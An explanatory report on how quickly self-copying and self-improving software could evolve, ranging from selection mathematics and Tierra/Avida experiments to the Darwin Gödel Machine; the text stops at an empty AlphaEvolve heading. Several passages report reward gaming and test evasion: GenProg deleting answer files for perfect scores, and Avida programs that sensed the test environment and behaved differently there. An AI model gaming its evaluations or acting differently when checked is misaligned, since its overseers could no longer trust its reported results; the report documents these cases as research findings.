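# How fast digital minds could evolve, and whether self-improvement erases the differences they start with

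## What the claim says and where it came from

A digital mind is software with general mental abilities. The term covers AI systems and still-hypothetical emulations of human brains. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that such minds could change and multiply far faster than living things, because a computer can copy a program in seconds and anyone with access to the program can rewrite it. One label for this idea is "hyper-evolution", but it is not a standard term in biology or computer science, and people use it to mean different things.

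The label usually covers two claims. The speed claim is that digital minds can evolve much faster than organisms do. The erasure claim is that once digital minds improve themselves, their starting point stops mattering, so a system that began on weak hardware or with a clumsy design ends up more or less where one with a better start does. The speed claim does not imply the erasure claim, because a fast process can preserve or widen starting differences. Erasure does not require speed either, since a slow process can also wear those differences away.

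### What evolution needs and what software supplies

Evolution happens wherever things multiply, their copies differ in ways they pass on, and some of those differences lead to more copies. These conditions (copying, inherited variation and selection) don't require cells or DNA, so the idea can also apply to software.

Software's clearest advantage is copying. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a human child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become a productive worker, whereas a new copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run it. Hardware therefore limits the population, much as food and medicine limit a human one. Sotala estimated that a mind needing 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it took over as many machines as the best malware of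 2012 could, each a hundred times faster than a personal computer of that year. Every input is a guess, but the estimate does not depend on the time needed to make a copy.

Variation is harder. A variant is a copy of a program that differs from its parent in its code, instructions or weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats code and design blueprints as the AI counterpart of the human genetic code, but random changes to ordinary code nearly always break it. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, observe that computer viruses copy themselves well enough but evolve mainly because human programmers keep altering them. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) similarly complains that many modern AI models are monolithic objects with no built-in way to vary. That is a fair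 description of a trained model left alone on a disk, but it matters less once people or other programs start editing the copies.

When they do, a copy can pass on what it learned while running, and an editor can choose a change because it looks promising. Both are mostly absent from biology. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist who believed it happened in animals. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve so quickly because their inheritance would be Lamarckian.

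Selection is the process by which fitter variants take a growing share of the population, and fitness is the rate at which a program's copies or descendants multiply. In a laboratory, a test score usually determines that rate, since the experimenter copies whatever scores well. A generation is one round of producing variants, testing them and choosing which to copy further. Sotala imagines a mind that makes thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself, tests them, and deletes those whose changes are harmful or neutral. He has the tests run over an extended period because some harms would show up only late. If he is right, the length of a generation will depend mainly on testing time, and faster copying will barely shorten it.

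All of this concerns populations because, as Farmer and Belin say of organisms, the ability to evolve belongs to a lineage and never to an individual. A single system can instead improve itself, and the strong form of this is called recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant self-improvement that increases the capacity to improve, beyond merely raising performance on a task. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives an example that falls short of this definition because the program improves itself without getting better at improving. The program rewrites other programs to make them faster, and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might bring a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after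 a few more the gains stop.

This report uses "self-improvement loop" as the broader term for a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. No single machine has to work on itself. *From AGI to ASI* states that the "self" is purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself no matter who carries out the steps.

Sotala notes that a mind that edits itself must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. An evolving population doesn't need that understanding because bad variants are deleted, but those variants use up hardware. Sotala's mind with a million test copies combines both methods, as do most of the realistic proposals.

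### Speed without erasure, and erasure without speed

A model by the economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao shows how the two claims come apart. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, imagine a population whose environment is in one of two states in each generation. Every individual takes one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the state leave offspring. If the first state comes up with probability *p*, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which a fraction *p* of the members take the first action. A lineage with some other fraction *f* loses growth in every generation, and the expected loss (in logarithms of population size) is

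$$R_p(f) = p \log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

Now the environment shifts, raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in ten thousand already has *f* = 0.6. The rest still have *f* = 0.4 and lose 0.081 per generation, or about 8% of their potential growth. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of recovering. In Darwinian evolution, nobody's behavior changes, and the well-adapted minority has to outgrow everyone else. In Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the gain on. In what they call agent-directed evolution, each generation first produces one or more variants, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best variant and then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

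In 200,000 simulated histories, cutting the loss to 1% of its initial size took about 145 generations for Darwinian evolution, 22 for Lamarckian evolution, and 6.2 for agent-directed evolution with one variant or 3.9 with ten. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, because every variant in the model moves in the right direction, and real edits don't always do so. The ranking also depends on the parameters. If learning had closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, Darwinian selection would have had the faster long-run rate, because even slow learning removes the differences that selection acts on.

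How much the starting share of well-adapted individuals matters depends on the mechanism. Under Darwinian evolution, making the minority ten times rarer delays adaptation by roughly 28 generations, but the population still arrives at the same behavior, and at the same long-run rate. Darwinian evolution therefore erases the starting difference, but the wait grows without limit as the minority gets rarer. If no individuals are well adapted at the start and there is no mutation, the population never adapts. Under the other two mechanisms, the starting share hardly matters, even when it is zero. So far, mechanisms that adapt quickly also seem to erase starting differences.

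Lo and Zhao also consider a case where the test that guides learning and search favors a value other than the true optimum. The majority then converges on the wrong value exactly as fast as it would have on the right one, and extra variants only get it there sooner. If the target in the example above is 0.5, the formula gives a permanent loss of 0.020 per generation, a quarter of the original loss. Whoever sets up the system chooses that target at the beginning, so it is a starting condition that persists.

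Natural selection can still correct the population, since the small minority with the right behavior keeps growing a little faster. On these numbers, the minority would need about 450 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 115 if the majority had never learned anything, because a majority that is nearly right is harder to displace. If the minority was missing from the start, selection never corrects the population. Starting shares therefore matter again when the test is bad, even though they had stopped mattering under a good test.

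### Four starting differences

In this report, "initial conditions" means what a system or its developer starts with. Four kinds need separate tests because the answer may differ for each.

Hardware is the most concrete starting difference between digital minds. It determines how fast a mind runs and how many copies can run at once. A hardware advantage might not matter for long, because software gains can be very large. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. On that evidence, a developer with inferior machines could make up a lot of ground with better algorithms. But if ideas spread, a rival with better machines can run the same algorithms and keep its hardware advantage.

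Design means the architecture, code and weights a system starts with. The claim that self-improvement erases initial differences is most plausible for design, since a system that can rewrite everything has no obvious reason to keep a bad original design. It is a separate question whether a system can reach every other design from a given start by rewriting itself.

A head start is a lead in time or capability over competitors. Whether it has been erased depends on how the lead is measured. If two developers both double their capability every year and one starts a year ahead, the leader stays one year ahead and twice as capable, but the absolute gap in capability doubles every year. Anyone who claims that a lead vanishes or grows rapidly therefore has to say which measure they are using.

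Goals include both what a system pursues and the test its developers use to judge improvement, like the evaluator's target in Lo and Zhao's model. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-rewriting program, such as its encoded goals, would have to stay fixed from generation to generation, as certain stretches of DNA have stayed nearly identical across related species. The answer matters for safety because careful work on the first system's goals would have no lasting effect if rapid improvement erased goals along with everything else. If goals persist, any mistakes in them will persist too.

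### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

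This argument supports rapid improvement and doesn't require a population or selection. Good only hinted at whether self-improvement would erase initial differences. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and declined to guess what principles its successors would devise. That suggests the original design might not last, which is a much weaker claim than that all designs would end up alike. Good also thought people would probably build the first machine in their own image.

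Writers described self-improvement in evolutionary terms almost from the start. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would set off "a rapid evolutionary process". Farmer and Belin made the comparison with biology explicit in 1990. They predicted that artificial organisms would emerge and reproduce within fifty to a hundred years, and that their evolution away from their initial form would be "extremely rapid" because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. In 2026 the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and others returned to the question of whether that control would remain human.

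The word "hyperevolution", or at least its best-known early use, comes from popular science. In *Out of Control* (1994), a book about machines and economies that behave like living systems, Kevin Kelly wrote of "metaevolution, or hyperevolution, or deep evolution, or perhaps even ultimate evolution". The four names suggest that he didn't intend any of them as a technical term. He meant evolution that changes its own methods. On his account, natural selection first worked on simple replicators, then acquired genes, then bodies that could learn, then human culture, and each step gave it a better way to search for the next. He expected artificial evolution to go the same way if left to run long enough. Howard Rheingold, reviewing the book, summed up its question as "Does evolution evolve?" This idea is closer to a self-improvement loop than to speed alone, and it doesn't imply that starting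 points stop mattering, since each stage in Kelly's history builds on the one before.

By 2012 the speed claim had become a list of specific advantages. Sotala, then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sorted them into hardware (faster thought, and more of it in parallel), self-improvement (better algorithms, new mental modules, editable motivation), co-operation (including copying) and human handicaps (such as biased reasoning). Small advantages add up on this view, since a mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month every year. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the same institute, published an overlapping list that year in *Intelligence Explosion* that included duplicability and editability. They also argued that copying could let a newly built AI with new skills quickly come to make up most of the population, which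 matters for evolution in particular.

Neither list amounts to an argument for erasure. Yampolskiy made the plainest one in 2015, when he proposed that all self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence will converge on the same software architecture, whatever the design of the "seed" AI. His reasoning is that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes and then shrink their code to run faster, until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. He concedes that convergence may fail if intelligence has no limit, if several programs tie for shortest, or if the systems specialize in different environments. He presents the idea as an intuition from a thought experiment and leaves open whether the process would take seconds or years.

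## How fast copying and selection can change a population of programs

Yampolskiy's argument does not include a timescale. For a population that changes only through copying and selection, though, a short formula gives the time a better variant needs to take over, based on the length of a generation and the size of the variant's advantage. The formula covers only the spread of a variant that already exists. For software, this spread is usually quicker than finding a better variant and establishing that it is better.

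### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a share *p* of a population belongs to a fitter variant, and that each of its members leaves *w* copies for every copy that a member of the rest leaves. The number *w* is the variant's relative fitness, so a 10% advantage means *w* = 1.1. After one generation the variant's share is

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}.$$

The odds of the variant against the rest, *p*/(1 − *p*), therefore multiply by *w* every generation, and the number of generations between two levels of odds is

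$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{final odds}/\text{starting odds})}{\ln w}.$$

When a variant grows from 1% to 99% of the population, the ratio of its copies to all other programs rises from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase.

| Advantage | Generations from 1% to 99% | Humans, 25 years per generation | Software, one day per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 23,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 96 | 2,400 years | 3 months |
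| Twofold | 13 | 330 years | 13 days |
| Tenfold | 4 | 100 years | 4 days |

The number of generations is the same for people and programs. Software is faster here only because its generations last a day instead of 25 years, which is about 9,000 times shorter. Starting out rare delays a variant only modestly, because the number of generations depends on the logarithm of the odds. If the 10% variant starts at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, it needs 193 generations instead of 96.

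A variant that exists as a single copy can also disappear by chance. If the number of copies each program leaves varies randomly around its average, following a Poisson distribution, a lone variant with a 10% advantage dies out more than four times in five, and one with a twofold advantage about one time in five.

An experimenter can avoid both the wait and the bad luck by testing a hundred variants and building the next generation entirely from the best one. This takes that variant from 1% to 100% of the population in a single step, so selection in a laboratory can be far stronger than anything in the table.

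### Differences feed selection, and copying errors can cancel its gains

How fast the whole population improves depends on how much its members differ. The statistician Ronald Fisher published this result in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection". For programs that copy themselves exactly, a simple version is

$$\Delta \bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the population's average fitness, $\Delta \bar{w}$ is its change over one generation, and the variance measures how widely fitness is spread around the average. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has 1.1, average fitness rises by 0.0024 per generation. If only 1% has the higher value, the rise is 0.0001. As the better variant approaches 100% the rise shrinks towards zero again, and then selection has nothing to do until something produces new differences.

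In *Information Geometry 16*, the mathematician John Baez gives a version in terms of information, in which the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. This rate measures how quickly the shares of the different types change, with each squared change divided by the type's current share. In Lo and Zhao's model, the individuals' own slow learning used up the variance in fitness.

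Fisher's formula ignores copying errors. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, includes them:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i).$$

Here *z* is any measurable trait, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of copies that program *i* leaves, and Δ*z<sub>i</sub>* is the difference in the trait between program *i* and its average copy. The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive when programs with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is an average over all the programs, and it measures how the trait changes between parent and copy. With perfect copying this term is zero, and if the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance and the equation reduces to Fisher's formula.

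Random errors usually make the last term negative, because most of them do damage. In the half-and-half population above, just one dead copy in every 440 cancels that generation's gain.

Errors can also stop a better variant from spreading. If a program has *L* instructions and each one is copied wrongly with probability *u*, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If any error destroys the variant's advantage, a variant *w* times as good as its rivals spreads only if *w*(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> is greater than 1. With an error rate of 1% and 100 instructions, 37% of copies are perfect, so *w* has to exceed 2.7, and a program twice as good as its rivals would lose ground. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) makes the general point that the reproductive rate limits how much information a population can maintain against random mutation.

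A related effect is called "survival of the flattest". Suppose one program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as a rival, but 85% of copying errors kill it, compared with 40% for the rival. The faster program wins when errors are rare, but above about 0.9 errors per copy the slower one wins because more of its copies work. Claus Wilke and colleagues found this reversal in evolving programs in 2001, in all twelve pairs they tested.

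Ordinary computers copy files almost without error, so the operators of a population of digital minds can choose both the rate of change and which changes to make. If their edits improve the copies on average, the last term of the Price equation is positive, and the population improves even where selection is weak. Using language models to write variants is an attempt to do this.

### Tierra and Avida

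Self-copying programs have been evolving in laboratories since about 1990, so there are records of how fast they evolve. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the first successful system, Tierra, and explained its design in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991). Random changes nearly always break ordinary code, so Ray wrote a simulated computer whose language has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses, which gives a randomly changed program a reasonable chance of running. To jump to another piece of code, a Tierra program names a short pattern, and the system searches nearby memory for the matching one. The simulation also contained the programs, which could not run outside it.

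Each run of Tierra began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Memory held 60,000 instructions. When it was 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. About one bit flipped at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. On a laptop of the time, which ran 12 million Tierra instructions an hour, the first program's descendants filled the memory in about two minutes.

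*Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) reports that programs in Tierra shrank overnight from 80 instructions to as few as 22, and that the work needed for one copy fell from 839 processor cycles to 146. This took more than 1,500 generations, which would be more than 37,000 years for humans. Evolution in Tierra was fast because its generations were short. The 5.75-fold improvement in copying averages only slightly more than a tenth of a percent per generation.

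Programs in Tierra evolved to exploit one another. A single flipped bit could make a program miscalculate its length as 45 instructions and leave its copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring was a parasite that reproduced by running a neighbor's copying routine. Hosts evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, caused parasites to copy the host's code instead of their own.

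Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, became the standard tool for this research. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes the main change from Tierra, which is that a program receives random binary numbers and gets extra processor time if it correctly performs a logical operation on them. Programs with more processor time copy themselves sooner, so the experimenter can reward computation as well as brevity.

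Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, used Avida to measure how much information evolving programs gather about their environment. Their population held 3,600 programs of 100 instructions each, and each instruction had a 1% chance of being miscopied. A generation took a few seconds, compared with hours for laboratory bacteria. In one run, a major improvement arrived between generations 2,991 and 3,194 and added about six instructions' worth of information. Specifying one of Avida's 28 instructions takes 4.8 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), so the programs gained roughly 27 bits in 203 generations, or one bit every seven or eight generations. They chose this interval because it contained a major improvement, so the rate is faster than usual.

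### Where the time goes

Avida models the hardware limit on a population by fixing the average number of instructions a program runs at 30 per tick of the simulation's clock, so when one program runs more, the others run fewer. On fixed hardware, each generation therefore takes longer in a larger population.

Faster hardware shortens an isolated population's generations in calendar time but does not change what evolves. Ray's essay *Evolution and the Medium* points out that time inside a computer runs in clock cycles, and that it makes no difference to the evolving programs whether a cycle lasts a nanosecond or a minute. Ray mentions an exception for networks, where the machines' relative speeds matter. Faster starting hardware therefore becomes an advantage once populations on different machines compete.

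Testing usually takes much longer than copying, so the one-day software generation in the table above is mainly an assumption about how long testing takes. One day may be too short for a digital mind whose important faults show up only late.

Small improvements also take many trials to detect. If two programs succeed on 50% and 51% of tasks, telling them apart with ordinary statistical confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 20,000 tasks for each program. At an hour of machine time per task, that is more than two years of machine time each. A gap of ten percentage points takes about 200 tasks. A 1% advantage can spread by natural selection without anyone measuring it, but only over hundreds of generations.

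Fast tests speed up evolution, and researchers often evolve robots in simulation because simulated physics can run much faster than physical trials. But these tests have loopholes, and evolving populations regularly exploit them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of examples from the researchers involved. Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement, and got tall rigid towers that fell over. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, once "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another GenProg experiment, one variant deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all the other variants received perfect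 scores.

Ofria wanted to study a population in Avida whose copying speed could not improve, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster. Copying speeds leveled off for a while and then started rising again. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. Ofria switched to random inputs. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up, so some of them passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally had to track copying speed along each line of descent and delete every program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

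A rising score in such an experiment measures how fast the population adapts to the test, but the trait the experimenter wanted may not be changing. People also had to spend time finding and closing each of these loopholes, and faster copying would not have reduced that time.

The last constraint is the supply of useful variants. When Adami and colleagues tried all 2,700 single-instruction changes to one evolved program, fewer than a fifth left it as good as before or better, and about 3% improved it. That is a large supply, but the language was designed to tolerate change. At Avida's error rate, a little over 40% of that program's copies would have been unharmed by copying errors.

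Even so, many generations can produce very little. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) started from a minimal program of 15 instructions and ran a hundred populations at each of several sizes. Each ran for 250,000 generations, or about six million years in human generations. The median number of logical operations the programs learned to perform was four in populations of ten, zero at every size tested between ten and 1,000, and one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000.

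The advantage of the tiny populations is surprising, because a bigger population tries more variants. But chance matters more in a small population, so slightly harmful insertions could spread. These made the programs longer and gave later mutations more material to work on. Large populations reached a similar length through rare insertions that helped immediately. The small populations' route was risky, and 47 of the hundred populations of ten went extinct. Their advantage also vanished when LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions. So making more copies does not reliably produce more novelty, at least when the changes are random.

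### How much information selection can add in a generation

There is also a theoretical limit on how much selection can achieve per generation, however good the test. If each program makes at most *K* copies and the population stays the same size, no variant's share can grow by more than a factor of *K* in one generation. A program with 20 yes-or-no choices all set correctly would turn up by chance about once in a million programs. If *K* is 2, its share can at most double each generation, so it needs about 20 generations to spread to the whole population. Selection therefore adds at most one bit per generation in this case, and at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits in general.

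The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 for a limit of one bit of information per doubling. He also noticed that J. B. S. Haldane's older "cost of selection", the number of deaths needed to establish a new gene, is the same as the information gained. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* confirms that this holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when parents mix their genes.

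The best-known dispute here is about recombination, or mixing. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay analyzed a simple model in which a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. Fitness rises by up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, and by on the order of √*G* bits with recombination.

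Recombination speeds up evolution by maintaining variation in fitness, which by Fisher's theorem determines how fast selection can raise the average. In a population of random genomes of *G* bits, the number of good bits varies by something like √*G* between individuals, so removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Without recombination, the population soon consists of near-identical descendants of a few winners, and the variation is gone. Recombination restores it by reshuffling the good bits into new combinations. For a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> bits, √*G* is 10,000, so evolution with recombination would be thousands of times as fast as without it.

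Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects MacKay's model. His own limit, from 1995, is log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation for a species with *N* offspring per couple, whether or not it reproduces sexually. His main objection is that MacKay added up contributions to fitness that should be multiplied. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme to work, so if one enzyme contributes zero, the whole product is zero. He also objects that MacKay counted good bits in the genome, when he should have counted information expressed in bodies and behavior.

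The objection to additivity is serious, but it doesn't establish Worden's limit, and he concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, but later added a note that a simulation with sexual reproduction failed to match his result. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound on the rate at which information can accumulate. They found that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on many separate places in the genome, which is close to MacKay's picture of many small effects. The limit of log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits looks solid for programs that copy without mixing. How far recombination can exceed it depends on whether separate improvements still work when combined, and for software that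 will vary from case to case.

The asexual limit is severe when tests are slow. At one bit per generation and one generation per day, selection adds at most 365 bits a year, about as much as 46 characters of plain text. Testing a million variants a day and keeping only the best adds at most 20 bits a day, or under a kilobyte a year. Bits measure how improbable a result is, not how valuable it is, so a kilobyte of well-chosen changes could matter a great deal, even though it is tiny next to the size of a modern AI model.

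The logarithm also reduces the effect of starting differences in hardware. If a test takes a day regardless of hardware, a developer who can test a million variants at once gains at most 20 bits per round, and one who can test a thousand gains at most 10. A thousandfold hardware advantage therefore only doubles the limit on information gained per round. This limit applies to blind variation without mixing, and it counts only the information that selection adds. It doesn't restrict the information that a programmer or a language model brings in by proposing a sensible change.

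### Why evolution in computers tends to stall

Even fast evolution may stop producing anything new. Researchers call evolution "open-ended" when it keeps generating novelty indefinitely, as life on Earth appears to have done. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, tried to measure this open-endedness. They gave every type in a system a counter that goes up for as long as the type exists, and added up the counters of all the types alive at a given moment. The total, called cumulative evolutionary activity, is large when a system contains many types that have lasted a long time.

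The researchers computed evolutionary activity for two catalogs of fossil families, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one with 3,358 families of marine animals, and for two simple artificial worlds. One world, Evita, is similar to Tierra and Avida but has no parasites. In the other, Bugs, simulated agents move around a grid looking for food. Activity was much lower in control versions of each world where survival was random, which suggests that the measure does reflect adaptation. Activity rose faster than linearly in the fossil record but showed no long-term trend in the artificial worlds. Most of the improvement in Evita came at the beginning of the run, and adaptation in Bugs ended after the first fifth. After that, equally good variants replaced one another at random.

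The comparison is rough because a fossil family is a much larger unit than a program's exact code, and because recent rocks are easier to sample than old ones, which exaggerates the rise. Bedau and colleagues raise the sampling problem and the possibility that life on Earth is still in an early phase like the first fifth of the Bugs run. But they doubt that more space, time or complexity would change the result for the artificial worlds. In their view, living things keep creating new niches for one another, so the supply of possible innovations grows. Neither artificial world had anything like that. They conjectured that Tierra would stall too, despite its parasites, but had not tested this.

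Alastair Channon replied in 2001 with Geb, a world of competing agents with evolving neural networks, and reported that it passed an activity test for unbounded evolution that Bedau and others had developed. If so, artificial evolution does not always stall. But the test shows only that new types keep arising and lasting, which can happen without the agents becoming more capable in any way people would care about.

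Adami and colleagues explain stalling differently. They argue that in a fixed environment, a large asexual population whose fitness depends only on its own code can gain information about that environment but not lose it. Simple environments still produce only simple programs, because there is little information to gain. In such an environment, shorter generations only make a population stop progressing sooner.

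## Language models that write their own variations

Random changes break most programs. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text and program code, can propose changes that work far more often because it has learned from a great deal of human programming. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built evolutionary systems that keep the copying, testing and selection of Tierra and Avida but use a language model to write the mutations.

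### What changes when a model proposes the edits

Mutations in nature arise whether or not they will help, but a language model receives a program, its test results and a description of the goal, and suggests an edit that should raise the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this process in evolutionary terms, with the model as the source of variation and an automatic evaluator as the fitness function. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Evolution through Large Models, a method by Joel Lehman and colleagues that used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

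Better edits reduce the number of variants a search has to test. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used small language models to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger models with more information in each prompt and needs only thousands. The comparison is rough because the two systems also differ in other ways. Directed edits still often fail. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the main example below, nearly half of the edited programs lost the basic ability to edit code.

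It also becomes routine for agents to inherit acquired improvements. An AI agent is a language model plus the code that lets it act, such as its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. When an agent fails at a task, a model can read the record of the failure and change the agent's code, and every later copy inherits the change. Some agents change during a task, such as Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Whatever a model works out during a task is lost afterwards unless it is stored in code or notes.

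Finally, a model can combine working parts from several programs in its prompt, even if they come from different lines of descent. The limit of log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits per generation for programs that copy without mixing therefore doesn't apply. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes blindly, whereas a model can consider whether two parts fit together before joining them, though it may get this wrong.

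### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a system built on a language model, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one programming agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The weights of the underlying model never change, so only the agent's code evolves. Each iteration has four steps.

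1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. If an agent has solved a share *α* of its test tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
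3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the strongest children attempt a further 140.
4. The child joins the archive if it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The formula favors good agents that have few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves 20%. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of becoming a parent, so a lineage that looks weak can still recover.

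Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each producing one child. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents viewed selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also rejected solutions that were empty or changed only the test files, and tried again.

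A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It made 80 children, working on two at a time, so making and testing each one took roughly eight hours. Testing probably accounted for most of the cost. Testing one child on 60 tasks cost about $350, and about 41 children worked well enough to attempt that many, which comes to some $14,000 before the longer tests.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed or changed, to find out which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task sample, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

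| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth version keeps its editor fixed to test whether self-improvement matters. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. A fixed editor can therefore produce more than half of the improvement, and letting the editor evolve adds the rest. The archive mattered more, because almost all of the gain disappeared without it. In the line of descent that led to the best agent, scores fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56, but a later agent beat all its predecessors.

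The versions without an archive or an evolving editor cost only about $10,000 each, which weakens these comparisons. They ran for the same number of iterations but did less testing. More money might have narrowed the gap, although the version with a fixed editor leveled off early.

OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same model. People had engineered OpenHands, while the evolved agent started from a much cruder design, yet their final scores were within one percentage point of each other. This fits the claim that self-improvement erases starting differences, in this case differences in the design of an agent's code, though a comparison of two agents is weak evidence.

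Instead, the differences between the underlying models grew when they shared the same improved code. With the starting agent's code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.0% and o3-mini 23.0%. With the code that had evolved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they solved 59.5%, 50.0% and 33.0%, respectively. The gap between the best and the worst widened from 4 points to 26.5, and the order reversed. This may be partly because the evolved code suits Claude models.

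Transfer was weaker on Polyglot, where the agent had evolved with o3-mini. Its code more than doubled o3-mini's score but raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each, from 32.0% and 35.6%. One point is only a few tasks, though Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the gains generalize. Most of the evolved code probably compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as well as the agent that had evolved there, while the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

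### AlphaEvolve

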